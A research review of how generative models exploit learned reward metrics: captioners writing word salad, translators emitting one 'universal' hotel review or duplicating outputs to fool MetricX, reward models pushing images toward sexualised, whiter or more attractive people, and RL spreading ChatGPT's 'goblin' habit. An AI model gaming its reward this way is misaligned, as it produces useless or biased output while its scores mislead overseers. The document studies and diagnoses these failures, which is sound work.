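The 0.102 gain in CLIPScore adds about 0.2 to this reward, while an ungrammatical caption can lose up to 1, so word salad no longer raises the total reward. The captions became readable again, and CLIPScore stayed above the MLE model's. CIDEr recovered only to 71.0. Cho and colleagues attribute such low scores partly to correct details that the references leave out.

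### Generic captions and what people preferred

A CIDEr reward has the opposite fault of favouring generic captions. For a street full of cyclists, the CIDEr-trained captioner wrote "a group of people riding bikes down a city street", which would fit thousands of pictures. The captioner trained with the grammar score also mentioned a blue sign. None of the five references mentions the sign, so under CIDEr those words could only lower the score. Even a detail that one of the five annotators mentions matches only one reference, while a phrase they all use matches all five. Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues similarly complain in *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (2024) that training on CIDEr pulls a captioner towards the "average" caption.

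The search results don't show that CIDEr training makes captions much more generic than MLE does. In the table, the share of pictures found first fell by less than one percentage point. Moratelli and colleagues ran the same comparison with three image encoders (the part of a captioner that processes the picture), and the share fell for two and rose for the third. Both kinds of training produce vaguer captions than a CLIP-based reward does.

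Cho and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of captions for 50 pictures, with ten annotators per picture. Annotators clearly preferred captions from the model trained on CLIPScore plus grammar to those from the CIDEr-trained captioner, by 51.0% to 30.8% with the rest tied, even though the preferred captions had a much lower CIDEr. Against the MLE model the result was 49.0% to 41.8%, which the paper also calls a strong preference. But even if the 500 choices were independent, a lead this large in either direction would arise about 9% of the time if annotators had no real preference, and ten choices about the same picture are not independent. The annotators did not see captions trained on CLIPScore alone.

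### A reward trained on the captioner's own mistakes

Randomly damaged captions may not resemble the faults that RL produces. Moratelli and colleagues therefore collected faulty captions from captioners they had trained on CLIPScore and on PAC-S, a related metric whose makers fine-tuned CLIP on cleaner captions. They fine-tuned CLIP again to score the faulty captions below the references, and used the resulting model as a reward, which they call Self-Cap.

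The collapse also occurred in their experiments, where RL on CLIPScore brought CIDEr down to between 1.1 and 3.1 with all three image encoders. They report that the captioner began to exploit the metric within a few steps, so a collapse doesn't always require long training. With one of the encoders, CIDEr was 112.4 after MLE, 1.1 after RL on CLIPScore, 40.7 after RL on PAC-S and 81.4 after RL on Self-Cap. The average caption contained 1.5 repeated words after MLE, 11.2 after RL on CLIPScore, 5.1 after RL on PAC-S and 2.6 after RL on Self-Cap.

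The captioners' own mistakes were important to this result. When Moratelli and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on hand-made errors instead, CIDEr reached only 41.2, and adding hand-made errors to the captioners' own lowered it from 81.4 to 60.4. However, Cho and colleagues also used hand-made errors for their grammar score, and it did about as well as Self-Cap in the closest comparison, with a CIDEr of 71.0 against 72.0 and slightly less repetition. Hand-made errors seem to work better in a separate grammar score than in a single similarity score.

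### One hotel review for many sentences

The main study for translation is *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*. Yan and colleagues first used maximum likelihood to train models to translate German, Chinese and Finnish to and from English. They then applied minimum risk training with 12 candidates per sentence, using one metric at a time, and kept the version of each model that scored highest on its training metric.

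Besides BLEU, BERTScore and BLEURT, they trained on three learned metrics. COMET and UniTE predict human ratings, and COMET also reads the source sentence. BARTScore uses a language model to calculate how probable one text is given another. The table shows the changes for English to German, using the version of UniTE that doesn't read the source. A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative.

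| Metric used as reward | That metric | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | +13% | −15% | +13% |
| UniTE | +19% | −32% | +3% |
| BLEURT | +15% | −100% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92% | −100% | −574% |

BLEU never rose above its starting value, probably because Yan and colleagues had already chosen the MLE model by its BLEU score. Training on BLEURT raised the BLEURT score by 15%, but the model no longer translated its input. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, it wrote the same German text, which praises a hotel's location and helpful staff twice and contains a misspelled word. For another 386, it wrote the same text with one letter capitalised. Together, these two versions make up more than a third of the test set's outputs.

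BLEURT gives this text 0.87 if the reference is "123", 0.90 if it is "a", and 0.83 if it is a wish for sunshine. Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal translation. BARTScore has them too, and a German-to-English translator trained on it often wrote only "Mallorca!" over and over. Training on a variant of BARTScore that measures how probable the reference is given the translation led to universal suffixes, which are endings that can follow a correct translation without lowering its score. The "stance" and "motion" endings of the CLIPScore captions seem similar, though they may even raise the score.

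### Why the review scores well, and why English output survived

RL can reinforce a hotel review only after the translator has produced one. The English–German training data contain many hotel reviews with nearly the same wording, such as "The room was clean and comfortable", so the base model had already learned to write them.

This doesn't explain why BLEURT scores the review so highly. BLEURT was trained on a large amount of synthetic data as well as human ratings. Yan and colleagues suggest that the synthetic data came from the same kind of text as the translator's training data and passed its imbalance on to BLEURT, but they didn't test this by retraining BLEURT without hotel reviews. BLEURT's design probably matters too. BLEU and BERTScore match words, so a translation that shares nothing with the reference scores low. BLEURT predicts a single number from the whole pair, and this number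 may not depend on the reference when the translation is unlike anything in BLEURT's training data. The likely cause for BARTScore is simpler, since a language model gives a repeated word a high probability.

Training on BLEURT did little harm when the output language was English. BLEU fell by 1% to 7%, and COMET and UniTE rose. But BLEURT rose by only 0.3% to 1.7% and peaked after 100 to 550 updates, compared with 5,750 for English to German. RL apparently could not raise BLEURT much further in English. Output in Chinese collapsed as it did in German. Finnish output degraded more than English but less than Chinese or German, with BLEU down by 51%.

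The paper gives no reason for the difference. Hotel reviews can't be the whole explanation, because the German-to-English translator learned from the same reviews in English. Translating into English doesn't protect a translator in general either, since training on BARTScore ruined translation into English from both German and Chinese. The difference therefore probably comes from BLEURT, which may have been trained on more human ratings of English text than of other languages. This training didn't find a universal translation in English for BLEURT, but one may still exist.

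### What the references or a second metric changed

Yan and colleagues tried two remedies for English to German. In one, they trained on a mixture of two losses (quantities that training tries to lower):

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MRT}} + (1 - \lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}}$$

A translation model that outputs a hotel review for every input has a large MLE loss. With $\lambda$ at 0.4 or 0.6, scores rose on the metrics trained on human ratings and stayed level on the others. Stopping pure minimum risk training before the collapse gave larger gains in BLEURT, COMET and UniTE but lowered BLEU and BERTScore.

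The other remedy was to train on BLEURT together with either BERTScore or COMET. The hotel review scores slightly higher on BLEURT but much lower on the other metric, so training no longer favors it. With BLEURT and COMET combined, the COMET score rose by about 14.5%, slightly more than when COMET was the only reward.

Yan and colleagues also measured the variety of the outputs, using the entropy of the sentence frequencies. Entropy is highest when every output is different, which for 3,003 sentences gives $\log_2 3003 \approx 11.55$. The human references reach this value, as do the translators trained on either pair of metrics. The translator trained on BLEURT alone has an entropy of 6.58, as if it picked at random from about 96 sentences. Entropy detects repetition but not mistranslation, because 3,003 different wrong sentences would also reach 11.55.

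### Held-out metrics as a warning

In both studies, the training metric rose while held-out metrics fell, so researchers could have noticed the collapse without reading any outputs. This check is easy, but its usefulness depends on which metric is held out.

A held-out metric can fail to reveal a bias that it shares with the reward. When Yan and colleagues trained the English-to-Chinese translator on BLEURT, BLEU fell by 97% and COMET turned negative, but BARTScore rose by 2.4%. A researcher who had held out only BARTScore would have seen both scores rise even though the translator was useless. Similarly, Cho and colleagues measured how many words from annotators' phrases appeared in each caption. This measure does not penalize surplus words, and it rose sharply for the captioner that wrote word salad.

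Metrics built on the same pretrained language model are more likely to share faults. Yan and colleagues found especially strong correlations between COMET and UniTE, which both use XLM-RoBERTa, and between BLEURT and BERTScore, which both use BERT. A rise in UniTE when COMET is the reward is therefore weaker evidence of better translations than it appears to be. But a shared model does not always hide a collapse. BERTScore fell by 107% when training on BLEURT ruined the English-to-German translator.

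A score can also fall without the translations getting worse. Training on COMET lowered BLEU by 3% to 15% in all six language directions. Yan and colleagues think the translation models had learned to paraphrase, which BLEU penalises even when the meaning is right. BLEURT scores rose slightly in every direction, which supports this explanation because BLEURT does not share a pretrained model with COMET. The study did not include the human evaluation needed to settle the question.

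### Translators trained on learned metrics since 2025

Recent translators start from much larger language models, and developers usually train them with GRPO. The trade-offs are still there. Feng, Cao and colleagues, in *MT-R1-Zero* (2025), trained a model with 7 billion parameters on BLEU, on COMETKiwi (a relative of COMET that needs no reference) or on their sum, without a KL penalty. They used XCOMET, another metric of the COMET family, as a held-out judge. These are the results for English to Chinese:

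| Training | BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 31.1 | 63.4 | 69.8 |
| RL on BLEU | 40.1 | 64.6 | 70.2 |
| RL on COMETKiwi | 23.1 | 72.1 | 79.4 |
| RL on both | 41.0 | 69.4 | 76.4 |

Training on COMETKiwi lowered BLEU by 8 points, though XCOMET scores showed no sign of a problem. Feng and colleagues attribute the drop to a difference in style, since BLEU encourages literal translations and COMETKiwi freer ones. Ye, Fu and colleagues saw BLEU fall in a similar experiment in *Translation with Thought* (2026), but concluded that the translator had learned to write vague paraphrases or copy words from the source. When they switched the reward to the sum of BLEU and COMET, both scores rose. However, neither score was then held out, and their overall quality measure averages these same two scores with COMETKiwi.

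*Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest recent counterpart to the hotel review. It trained a model with 8 billion parameters to improve translation into languages for which few human translations exist, so the reward had to work without references. The reward used MetricX, a leading learned metric that can score a translation from the source alone. The table shows how adding terms to the reward changed the outputs. Human references in the test set average 62 tokens (words or word fragments). spBLEU is a multilingual version of BLEU, and the last column counts translations into the wrong language as complete failures.

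| Reward | Wrong language | Length in tokens | spBLEU | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX + language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| MetricX + language check + word alignment | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

MetricX doesn't check which language a translation is in. After training on it alone, the model used the wrong language more than nine times out of ten, even with a KL penalty. MetricX can also take a reference, which goes after the translation. A much smaller model learned to exploit this by writing every translation twice, so that the second copy would pass for a reference.

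Using XCOMET as a held-out metric would not have revealed the wrong-language outputs. It gives 97.9 out of 100 to a Korean translation of an English sentence about gymnastics that the model should have translated into Chinese. The collapse is visible in the XCOMET column only because Liu, Ouyang and colleagues gave every wrong-language output the minimum score.

They repaired the reward in two steps. First, they used a language-identification program to give any output in the wrong language the lowest possible reward. This fixed the language, but spBLEU stayed below the base model's, which they attribute to translations that add material. The base model's outputs were even longer, so length can't be the whole reason. They then added a word-alignment score, which matches words in the source with words in the translation and falls if either side has words left over. With this term, spBLEU exceeded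 the base model's, and the translations were close to the references in length.

XCOMET, though, is slightly higher without the alignment score. As Liu, Ouyang and colleagues raised that score's weight in steps from 0 to 20, spBLEU rose from 12.9 to 19.7 while XCOMET fell by about one point. Someone relying on XCOMET would therefore have chosen a different reward from someone relying on spBLEU. They trusted spBLEU, reasoning that RL on one learned metric can also inflate others. Human judges preferred the final model to the base model by 42% to 24% for Azerbaijani to Portuguese and by 51% to 10% for English to Kannada. This confirms that the complete method helps, but the judges didn't compare the different rewards.

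Developers of large translation systems now plan for such faults. The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward that combines XCOMET, scores from a chat model, a check on key terms and a penalty for repetition. The team added the penalty because its models tended to repeat themselves late in RL training.

### When one metric both trains and judges

The problem is harder to see when the outputs don't collapse and the metric merely overrates a good system. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, in *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025), call this metric interference, which occurs when researchers evaluate a model with a metric that also shaped its outputs, or with a related one. They didn't study RL, and their strongest results concern minimum Bayes risk decoding, which is related to best-of-N. The translator samples a set of candidates, the metric scores each one as if the others were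 references, and the candidate with the best average score becomes the output.

When COMET was used for selection, a strong English-to-Chinese translation model gained 1.2 COMET points and lost 4.3 BLEU points. Its XCOMET and MetricX scores also improved, though neither metric was used for selection. The conflict between metrics came from a minority of sentences. COMET and an n-gram metric moved in the same direction for about 63% of the translations, but for roughly a third, COMET rose while the n-gram metric fell. COMET's scores diverged from human scores in a similar way.

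This affected WMT24, the 2024 edition of the main yearly contest for translation systems. A system that selected its outputs with COMET came first in all 11 language pairs according to the automatic ranking, but not according to human judges. The organisers had based the automatic ranking on MetricX and COMETKiwi, but leaving COMET out was not enough to remove the bias.

Pombal and colleagues then measured how well each metric reproduced the human ranking of this system against its competitors, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. COMET scored 0.828, and XCOMET and MetricX did no better, at 0.820 and 0.822. An n-gram metric that compares character sequences scored only 0.596. So an n-gram metric can be used to detect that a translator has collapsed, but it is poor at ranking good translators.

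Pombal and colleagues' correction predicts the score COMET would have given a translation if COMET had not influenced it. They fit a model that estimates COMET from other metrics, using translations from systems that no metric had shaped, and use the estimate in place of the real score. In the main test, the estimate matched COMET's 0.828 across all comparisons and reached 0.685 among the best systems, where COMET reached 0.678, so the improvement is small at most. They expect interference to be weaker when a metric changes a model's parameters than when it picks the outputs directly. Nobody has yet shown this for RL, and the collapses under BLEURT and MetricX suggest that it depends on how far the training goes.

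Some researchers have changed their procedures in response. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) selects outputs with one metric, then evaluates them with five others and with human judges. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), by Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, warns that its automatic ranking of contest entries may favour systems that choose their outputs with a metric, and says that the official results will come from human evaluation.

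## Image generators steered by scores learned from human choices

Image reward models tend to give attractive faces higher scores, and HPS and ImageReward rank white people above others regardless of the prompt. How much these biases affect the generated images depends partly on how a developer uses the score.

### Changing the weights, the noise or the choice

Most image generators start from a grid of random numbers, called noise, and turn it into a picture by removing noise in one or more steps, guided by the prompt. A network performs each step. A developer can use a reward model to change the network's weights, change the starting noise, or choose among finished pictures.

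Training changes the generator's weights, so it affects every picture the generator makes afterwards. RL treats each denoising step as an action and gives a reward only for the finished picture. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu and colleagues distinguish such methods from those that use the reward's gradient. A reward model is a neural network, so to calculate this gradient, a computer can work out how a slight change to each pixel would affect the score and trace the effect back through the generator to its weights. Both approaches raise the average reward, but RL can only reinforce pictures that the generator already samples, whereas the gradient can also push a picture towards something the generator has not yet sampled.

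Noise optimisation keeps the generator's weights fixed and adjusts the starting noise of a single picture until the picture scores higher. Best-of-N, which Xu used with four candidates, selects the highest-scoring picture without adjusting the weights or the noise.

Abdel Magid and colleagues used only noise optimisation. Mannering and colleagues also used it, but they changed the weights of two image generators through the reward's gradient as well. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, did the same with a video generator. Noise optimisation can show which way a reward model pushes pictures, but not how far training would move the generator.

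### Sexualised pictures

The method that Abdel Magid and colleagues used, ReNO, looks for the noise whose picture scores highest:

$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\max_{\varepsilon} R\big(G(\varepsilon, p),\, p\big)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the noise, $p$ is the prompt, $G$ is the generator with fixed weights, and $R$ is the reward model's score. ReNO approaches this optimum in small steps:

$$\varepsilon_{k+1} = \varepsilon_k + \eta\, \nabla_{\varepsilon_k}\Big[K(\varepsilon_k) + \lambda\, R\big(G(\varepsilon_k, p),\, p\big)\Big]$$

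The step size is $\eta$, and $K$ is a regularisation term that keeps the noise similar to ordinary random noise. The weight of the reward is $\lambda$, and a negative $\lambda$ makes the method search for low scores. The researchers ran 100 of these update steps per picture on three single-step generators (SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α).

They used ReNO's default reward-model weights, which range from 0.01 for CLIP to 5 for HPS. The scores have different scales, so a larger weight doesn't necessarily mean a stronger influence on the optimization, but the influence may still have differed between reward models. Comparisons between reward models therefore partly reflect the choice of weights.

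The prompts in the first experiment stated a gender and in some cases a race and one of 35 everyday situations, as in "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". A classifier assigned each picture one of four levels of sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, and the researchers counted every picture above the lowest level. They also measured skin exposure, which is bare skin on the body as a share of all visible skin, clothing and hair.

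PickScore caused the largest increases in both flagged pictures and skin exposure. Averaged over the generators, it raised the rate of flagged pictures by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Skin exposure increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. The largest increase in the flagged rate, 25 points, came from PickScore with PixArt-α. On SD-Turbo, ImageReward and LAION-Aesthetics also raised the flagged rate more for women than for men.

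Prompts about riding a bike or eating a pizza don't include a request for less clothing, so a better match to the text can't explain these changes. The researchers acknowledge that the classifier may flag women's bodies more readily than men's, but the skin measure doesn't depend on that judgement and gives a similar ratio. The likely source is PickScore's training data. Anonymous users of a web application wrote the prompts in that data and chose the pictures they liked. Abdel Magid and colleagues note that earlier work found child sexual abuse material in the dataset. They didn't test this explanation by retraining PickScore on cleaner data.

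### From non-white to white

The second experiment used prompts for 15 occupations that left race and gender open, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". The researchers wanted to start from pictures of people of different races and both genders. The generators rarely produce such variety from neutral prompts, so the researchers searched for noise that would produce it.

For each combination of race, gender and occupation, another generator produced three reference images from a prompt that specified the full combination. The search then adjusted random noise for 200 steps, using a prompt that stated the gender, to make the result more similar to the references as measured by CLIP. It did the same for another 200 steps with the neutral prompt. When the search succeeded, the neutral prompt and the adjusted noise produced, for example, a picture of a Black female doctor. It didn't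 always succeed, so the groups were unequal in size.

The researchers then optimised this noise for each reward model and classified the person pictured before and after. Their classifier used CLIP to compare each picture with the average photographs of eight groups of real people, who had reported their own race and gender.

| Reward model | Non-white pictures classified as white afterwards |
|---|---|
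| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

Pictures that initially showed white people nearly always continued to do so. More than 39% of the pictures of women became pictures of men under ImageReward, and more than 26% did under CLIP.

Abdel Magid and colleagues suggest that the scores cause this, because HPS and ImageReward also ranked white people highest in the audit. But the starting pictures could also explain it. It took 400 search steps to find noise that made a neutral prompt produce a Black doctor, and a small disturbance might be enough to return the picture to the generator's usual white doctor, even if the reward model had no racial preference.

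The researchers included a control reward unrelated to people, called Incompression, which could test for such drift. It depends only on the amount of fine detail in a picture. If optimising for it left race unchanged, disturbance alone could not explain the shift. But the control doesn't resolve the question, because their discussion of race gives no result for it and their description of it is inconsistent. In the main text it rewards fine detail, but in the appendix formula it rewards the absence of detail.

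The better evidence comes from a run with the reward reversed, in which the method looked for noise that lowered the score. Non-white people mostly stayed non-white, and under HPS and ImageReward more of the others became Black. If disturbing the picture in any way returned it to the generator's default, this run should also have turned people white. The regularisation term acts in the same direction in both runs and can't explain the difference either, so the direction of the reward clearly matters.

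That still doesn't establish that the reward model prefers white people. It might simply give higher scores to pictures that are typical for the prompt. Raising the score would then move an unusual picture towards the generator's default and lowering it would move the picture away, producing the same pattern in both runs. Low-scoring pictures may also be darker or more distorted, which a classifier that compares them with studio portraits could mistake for a change of race. Starting from white doctors and using a generator whose default is not white would separate a preference for white people from a preference for typical pictures.

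Using CLIP as the classifier is another weakness, because CLIP also helped to find the starting noise and served as one of the rewards. HPS is a further-trained version of CLIP. Optimising for these scores could change features that CLIP associates with white people without changing how a person would describe the picture. This probably isn't the main cause of the measured shift, because ImageReward, which is built on a different network, also turned most non-white people white, and the changes are easy to see in the published examples. But the exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the shift, and a check by human judges would have helped.

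The 89.2% applies only to pictures that start as non-white, so a typical user would notice a smaller change. If 10% of a generator's doctors were non-white, the same rate would reduce them to about 1%. This would be a serious loss for those groups, but it would change only about 9% of all the doctor pictures.

### Younger, more feminine and more attractive faces

To measure attractiveness automatically in their generation experiments, Mannering and colleagues trained a network on two collections of photographs with human ratings. The network gives each face a score from 0 to 1, and it matched the labels on 81% of held-out celebrity photographs.

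They first fine-tuned the weights of two generators. They used HPSv2.1 for Stable Diffusion v1.5, an older general-purpose generator, and PickScore for a small generator that produces only celebrity-style faces. After each of three passes over the training prompts, they generated 5,000 pictures. Predicted attractiveness trended upwards for both generators.

They then made 1,000 faces with the celebrity generator before and after training, using the same noise each time, and used a separate network to classify age, gender and race. Training tended to make the faces younger and more feminine. It also made them less varied in race, often turning non-white faces white.

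The generator was fine-tuned and its starting noise was random, so the result doesn't depend on an artificial search. It agrees with Abdel Magid and colleagues on race, though they report the largest shifts under HPS and ImageReward. There is no control trained on a score that doesn't favor some faces over others, so some of the change may come from fine-tuning in general. The sample pictures also have fewer visual flaws after training, which alone may raise the faces' attractiveness values.

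Mannering and colleagues also tested whether a reward model can override the user's request. They ran ReNO with HPSv2.1 on 5,000 pictures per generator, using the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". With PixArt-α, average attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 in 20 steps. With SDXL-Turbo, it rose from 0.49 to 0.69, but that generator's starting pictures hadn't matched the prompt very well.

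PixArt-α's HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348 as the optimisation produced an attractive face, even though HPSv2.1 takes the prompt into account and should have penalised the mismatch. The drift that complicates the race experiment is not a problem here, because PixArt-α's default for this prompt was an unattractive face and the optimisation moved the picture away from it.

The effect is large because noise optimisation raises the score so much. The average rose by about seven times the starting scores' standard deviation of 0.009. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, no practical best-of-N selection would find a picture that far above the average. The experiment shows what HPSv2.1 rewards in the extreme, and ordinary selection with the same score would have a much weaker effect.

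In a smaller test, the researchers ran 50 steps on PixArt-α with prompts for an unattractive face, a face and an attractive face, using 100 pictures for each. The faces in all three sets ended up very attractive. Of the 300 faces, 61 changed from male to female and 3 from female to male, and nearly all of those that changed age group became younger. The classifier labelled every face as white before and after, so this test could not have detected a shift towards white faces.

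The feminine shift is the opposite of the result from Abdel Magid and colleagues, in which many women became men. The experiments used different reward models, and the prompts in one specified people at work while those in the other specified only a face. A reward model can favour men for some prompts and women for others, as CLIPScore did with professions, so neither result supports a general rule about gender.

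### Video generators before and after training

Cai and colleagues studied the most complete chain, from human choices through reward models to a trained generator. Their prompts describe a person doing one of 42 things, such as baking or fishing, in a fixed setting. One set identifies the character only as "a person", and another adds one of seven ethnicities but doesn't specify gender. The researchers generated ten videos per prompt, and three vision-language models labelled the main character's gender and ethnicity in 16 frames of each video.

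They checked 400 of the videos by hand. The automatic labels correlated with human ones at 0.89 for gender and 0.73 for ethnicity, so the gender results are more reliable.

Cai and colleagues fine-tuned a fast version of VideoCrafter2, a public video generator, separately on three reward models, HPSv2.0, HPSv2.1 and PickScore, using the gradient of each score on the video frames. They also measured the gap between each reward model's scores for men and women on still pictures from another generator, with prompts that didn't mention gender.

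Another experiment used two reward models deliberately trained to have opposite gender biases. Both learned from the same 2.94 million pairs of pictures, in which a man and a woman of the same ethnicity do the same thing. For one model, the picture of the man was always labeled as the right choice, and the labels were reversed for the other. Both models also learned from about 540,000 pairs of pictures without faces.

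The paper reports gender as the number of men minus the number of women, divided by the total. The table converts this into the share of men. The score gaps are in standard deviations, and a positive gap means higher scores for men.

| Reward used in training | Score gap | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
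| Built to prefer men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Built to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% |

The last two rows are the best evidence that training passes a reward model's preference on to a generator. Both generators had the same base model and training method, and their reward models learned from the same pictures. Only the labels were swapped, yet the generators differ by 33 percentage points, which neither fine-tuning in general nor a flaw in the pictures could explain.

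In all five cases, the share of men in the videos shifted in the direction of the score gap, but the sizes of the shifts don't match the sizes of the gaps. HPSv2.1 has a far smaller gap than the reward model built to prefer women, yet it lowered the share of men slightly more. The small effect of HPSv2.0 is easier to explain, because the generator already showed men 90% of the time and had little room to show more.

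One reason for the mismatch may be that the audit compared men and women in finished pictures, while training can change anything in the picture. If HPSv2.1 scores attractive faces much higher, and turning a man into a young woman is an easy way to produce one, the share of women would grow even though the measured gender gap is small. This would fit the results of Mannering and colleagues, but neither study tested it. The gap also does not measure optimisation strength, which may have differed between the runs.

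Cai and colleagues chose not to train a neutral reward model, arguing that it would only reinforce the base model's preference for men. This can happen without a KL penalty, but with one, the optimal policy would not strengthen that preference. In either case, a neutral reward model would have been the most useful control.

### Transfer without amplification

The video study's experiments gave mixed results, although according to its abstract this kind of training strengthens bias. Training on HPSv2.0 made the videos more male, but training on HPSv2.1 or PickScore made them considerably more balanced, because the preferences of those two reward models were opposite to the base model's. In both of those cases, the reward model's bias carried over to the videos and reduced the generator's own bias.

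A reward model is only one source of bias, as the imbalance in the base model shows. The clips in WebVid-10M, a collection used to train the base generators, show slightly more women than men for these activities. Cai and colleagues suspect that the strong skew toward men came from the image generator on which the video generator was built.

They also compared two pairs of published models. ModelScope showed men in 74% of its videos, and InstructVideo, which was developed from ModelScope using HPSv2.0, showed them in 76%, a difference that is not significant (p = 0.11). In the second pair, VideoCrafter2 showed men in 88% of its videos and T2V-Turbo in 92% (p = 0.009). T2V-Turbo's developers had used HPSv2.1, which made the videos show women much more often in the controlled experiment, but they combined it with two other scores that may have outweighed it. Auditing one score is therefore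 not enough to predict the effect of a combination.

The evidence that the bias comes from human choices is weaker than the evidence that it passes from reward model to video. In HPDv2, the data behind HPSv2.0, annotators preferred men for 18 of the 26 activities with enough pairs. In Pick-a-Pic, the data behind PickScore, they preferred women for 11 of 18. By chance, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 7 would occur about half the time, and one at least as uneven as 18 to 8 about 8% of the time. Counting activities is a crude test because it ignores how strong each preference is, and it doesn't show much about Pick-a-Pic.

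### Ethnicity in the videos

The paper's main score is misleading for ethnicity. The score is a group's share of the videos minus the share it would have if all groups were equal. But in the table of trained models, the equal share counts only the groups that appeared. Four groups appeared in the base model's videos, so the equal share was 25%. Only two appeared after training on HPSv2.0, so it was 50%. The score for white people fell by 0.27, which looks like a great improvement, but it fell mainly because other groups no longer appeared.

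Converting the scores back into shares gives a different picture. With 42 prompts and ten videos for each, there are 420 videos per model:

| Reward used in training | Videos of white people | Share | Ethnic groups that appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 374 | 89% | 4 |
| HPSv2.0 | 364 | 87% | 2 |
| HPSv2.1 | 390 | 93% | 2 |
| PickScore | 371 | 88% | 5 |

None of the three reward models had much effect on the share of white people. After training on HPSv2.0 or HPSv2.1, everyone in the videos was labelled white or Middle Eastern, though the base model had produced only five videos of Black people and seven of East Asian people. The overall measure of diversity did not change significantly for any of the three rewards, but the change for HPSv2.1 came close to significance (p = 0.064).

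Noise optimisation for HPS turned nine in ten non-white people white. Training on HPSv2.1 reduced the number of non-white people by about a third, from 46 to 30, while training on HPSv2.0 slightly increased it. The comparison isn't direct, because the generators, prompts and classifiers differ, but it suggests that the rates from noise optimisation poorly predict the effects of training.

Training also made the labels steadier within each video. The share of videos with the same ethnicity label in every frame rose from 57% to 83% with HPSv2.1, and the share with the same gender label in every frame rose from 89% to 98% with HPSv2.0. Cai and colleagues interpret this as bias becoming more persistent. Part of the increase may come from better video quality, since a face that is blurred in some frames will get different labels even if the person never changes.

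### How much of this applies to reinforcement learning

The experiments that changed the generator's weights all used the gradient of the reward, and Cai and colleagues caution that RL may behave differently. RL might more slowly change a generator that produces almost only men or almost only white people, because so few of its samples show anyone else. But when Liu and colleagues used RL to train two versions of Stable Diffusion on PickScore, the models produced similar-looking people and similar compositions even from different starting noise. They measured variety by general visual similarity, which doesn't show which groups disappear.

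*Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) instead uses RL to make generated pictures more representative.

Many image generators are now trained on human preferences. In August 2026, Mannering and colleagues looked up all 18 models on a popular leaderboard for generators with public weights. Ten had been trained on human preferences in some form, three had not, and the documentation of the other five was unclear. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes RL with separate reward models for aesthetics, match to the prompt and portraits, each trained on its own set of human preferences. The portrait reward is meant to improve anatomy, facial proportions and the texture of skin and hair. If its annotators also favoured attractive faces, this reward would pass their preference on to the generator. The developers have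 the model from before and after RL, so they could run the prompts from the video study on both versions and count who appears.

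## Chat models: how a rewarded habit spreads

The experiments on image and video generators mostly used one reward at a time. Developers of commercial chat models combine many rewards, apply them under many instructions, and train new versions partly on text that earlier versions wrote. A habit that one reward reinforces can therefore appear in conversations where that reward never applied, and in models trained later. The best-documented example is ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin".

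### The goblins in ChatGPT

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the investigation that followed. A safety researcher had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins in the model's answers and asked for a count. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increases did not seem alarming at the time, and OpenAI doesn't say how common the words were before the launch.

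Mentions of the creatures increased again with GPT-5.4, and this time the investigators found them concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. Choosing it added a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) describing a nerdy mentor who uses playful language to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions of "goblin" as a response in another style.

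The prompt explains part of this, but the words had also become more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the scores of outputs the model had produced during RL. Within each task, Codex compared outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs containing neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

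OpenAI doesn't report the number of datasets, the size of the gaps or the results for the other rewards. The outputs also differed in more than one word, since an answer with a goblin in it may be more playful throughout, and this reward was supposed to favour playfulness. The reason for the gap doesn't affect whether RL spreads the word, but it does affect how to fix the problem. If the reward favours whimsical metaphors in general, other words can still spread after one is removed from the training data. OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, but that the model also overused raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which suggests that the preference was broader than one word.

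### The same rise without the prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. During training, it tracked how often the model mentioned goblins and gremlins with and without that prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

The formulas for the optimum can't produce this result. They treat each input separately, so a reward under one prompt doesn't change the probabilities under any other. But a real network uses the same parameters for all prompts. If training raises the number the network computes for "goblin" by the same amount everywhere, the odds of the word grow by the same factor everywhere, and the word remains much rarer in ordinary conversations than in Nerdy ones. We would expect these equal proportions if the model had learned to use the word more often but not when to use it.

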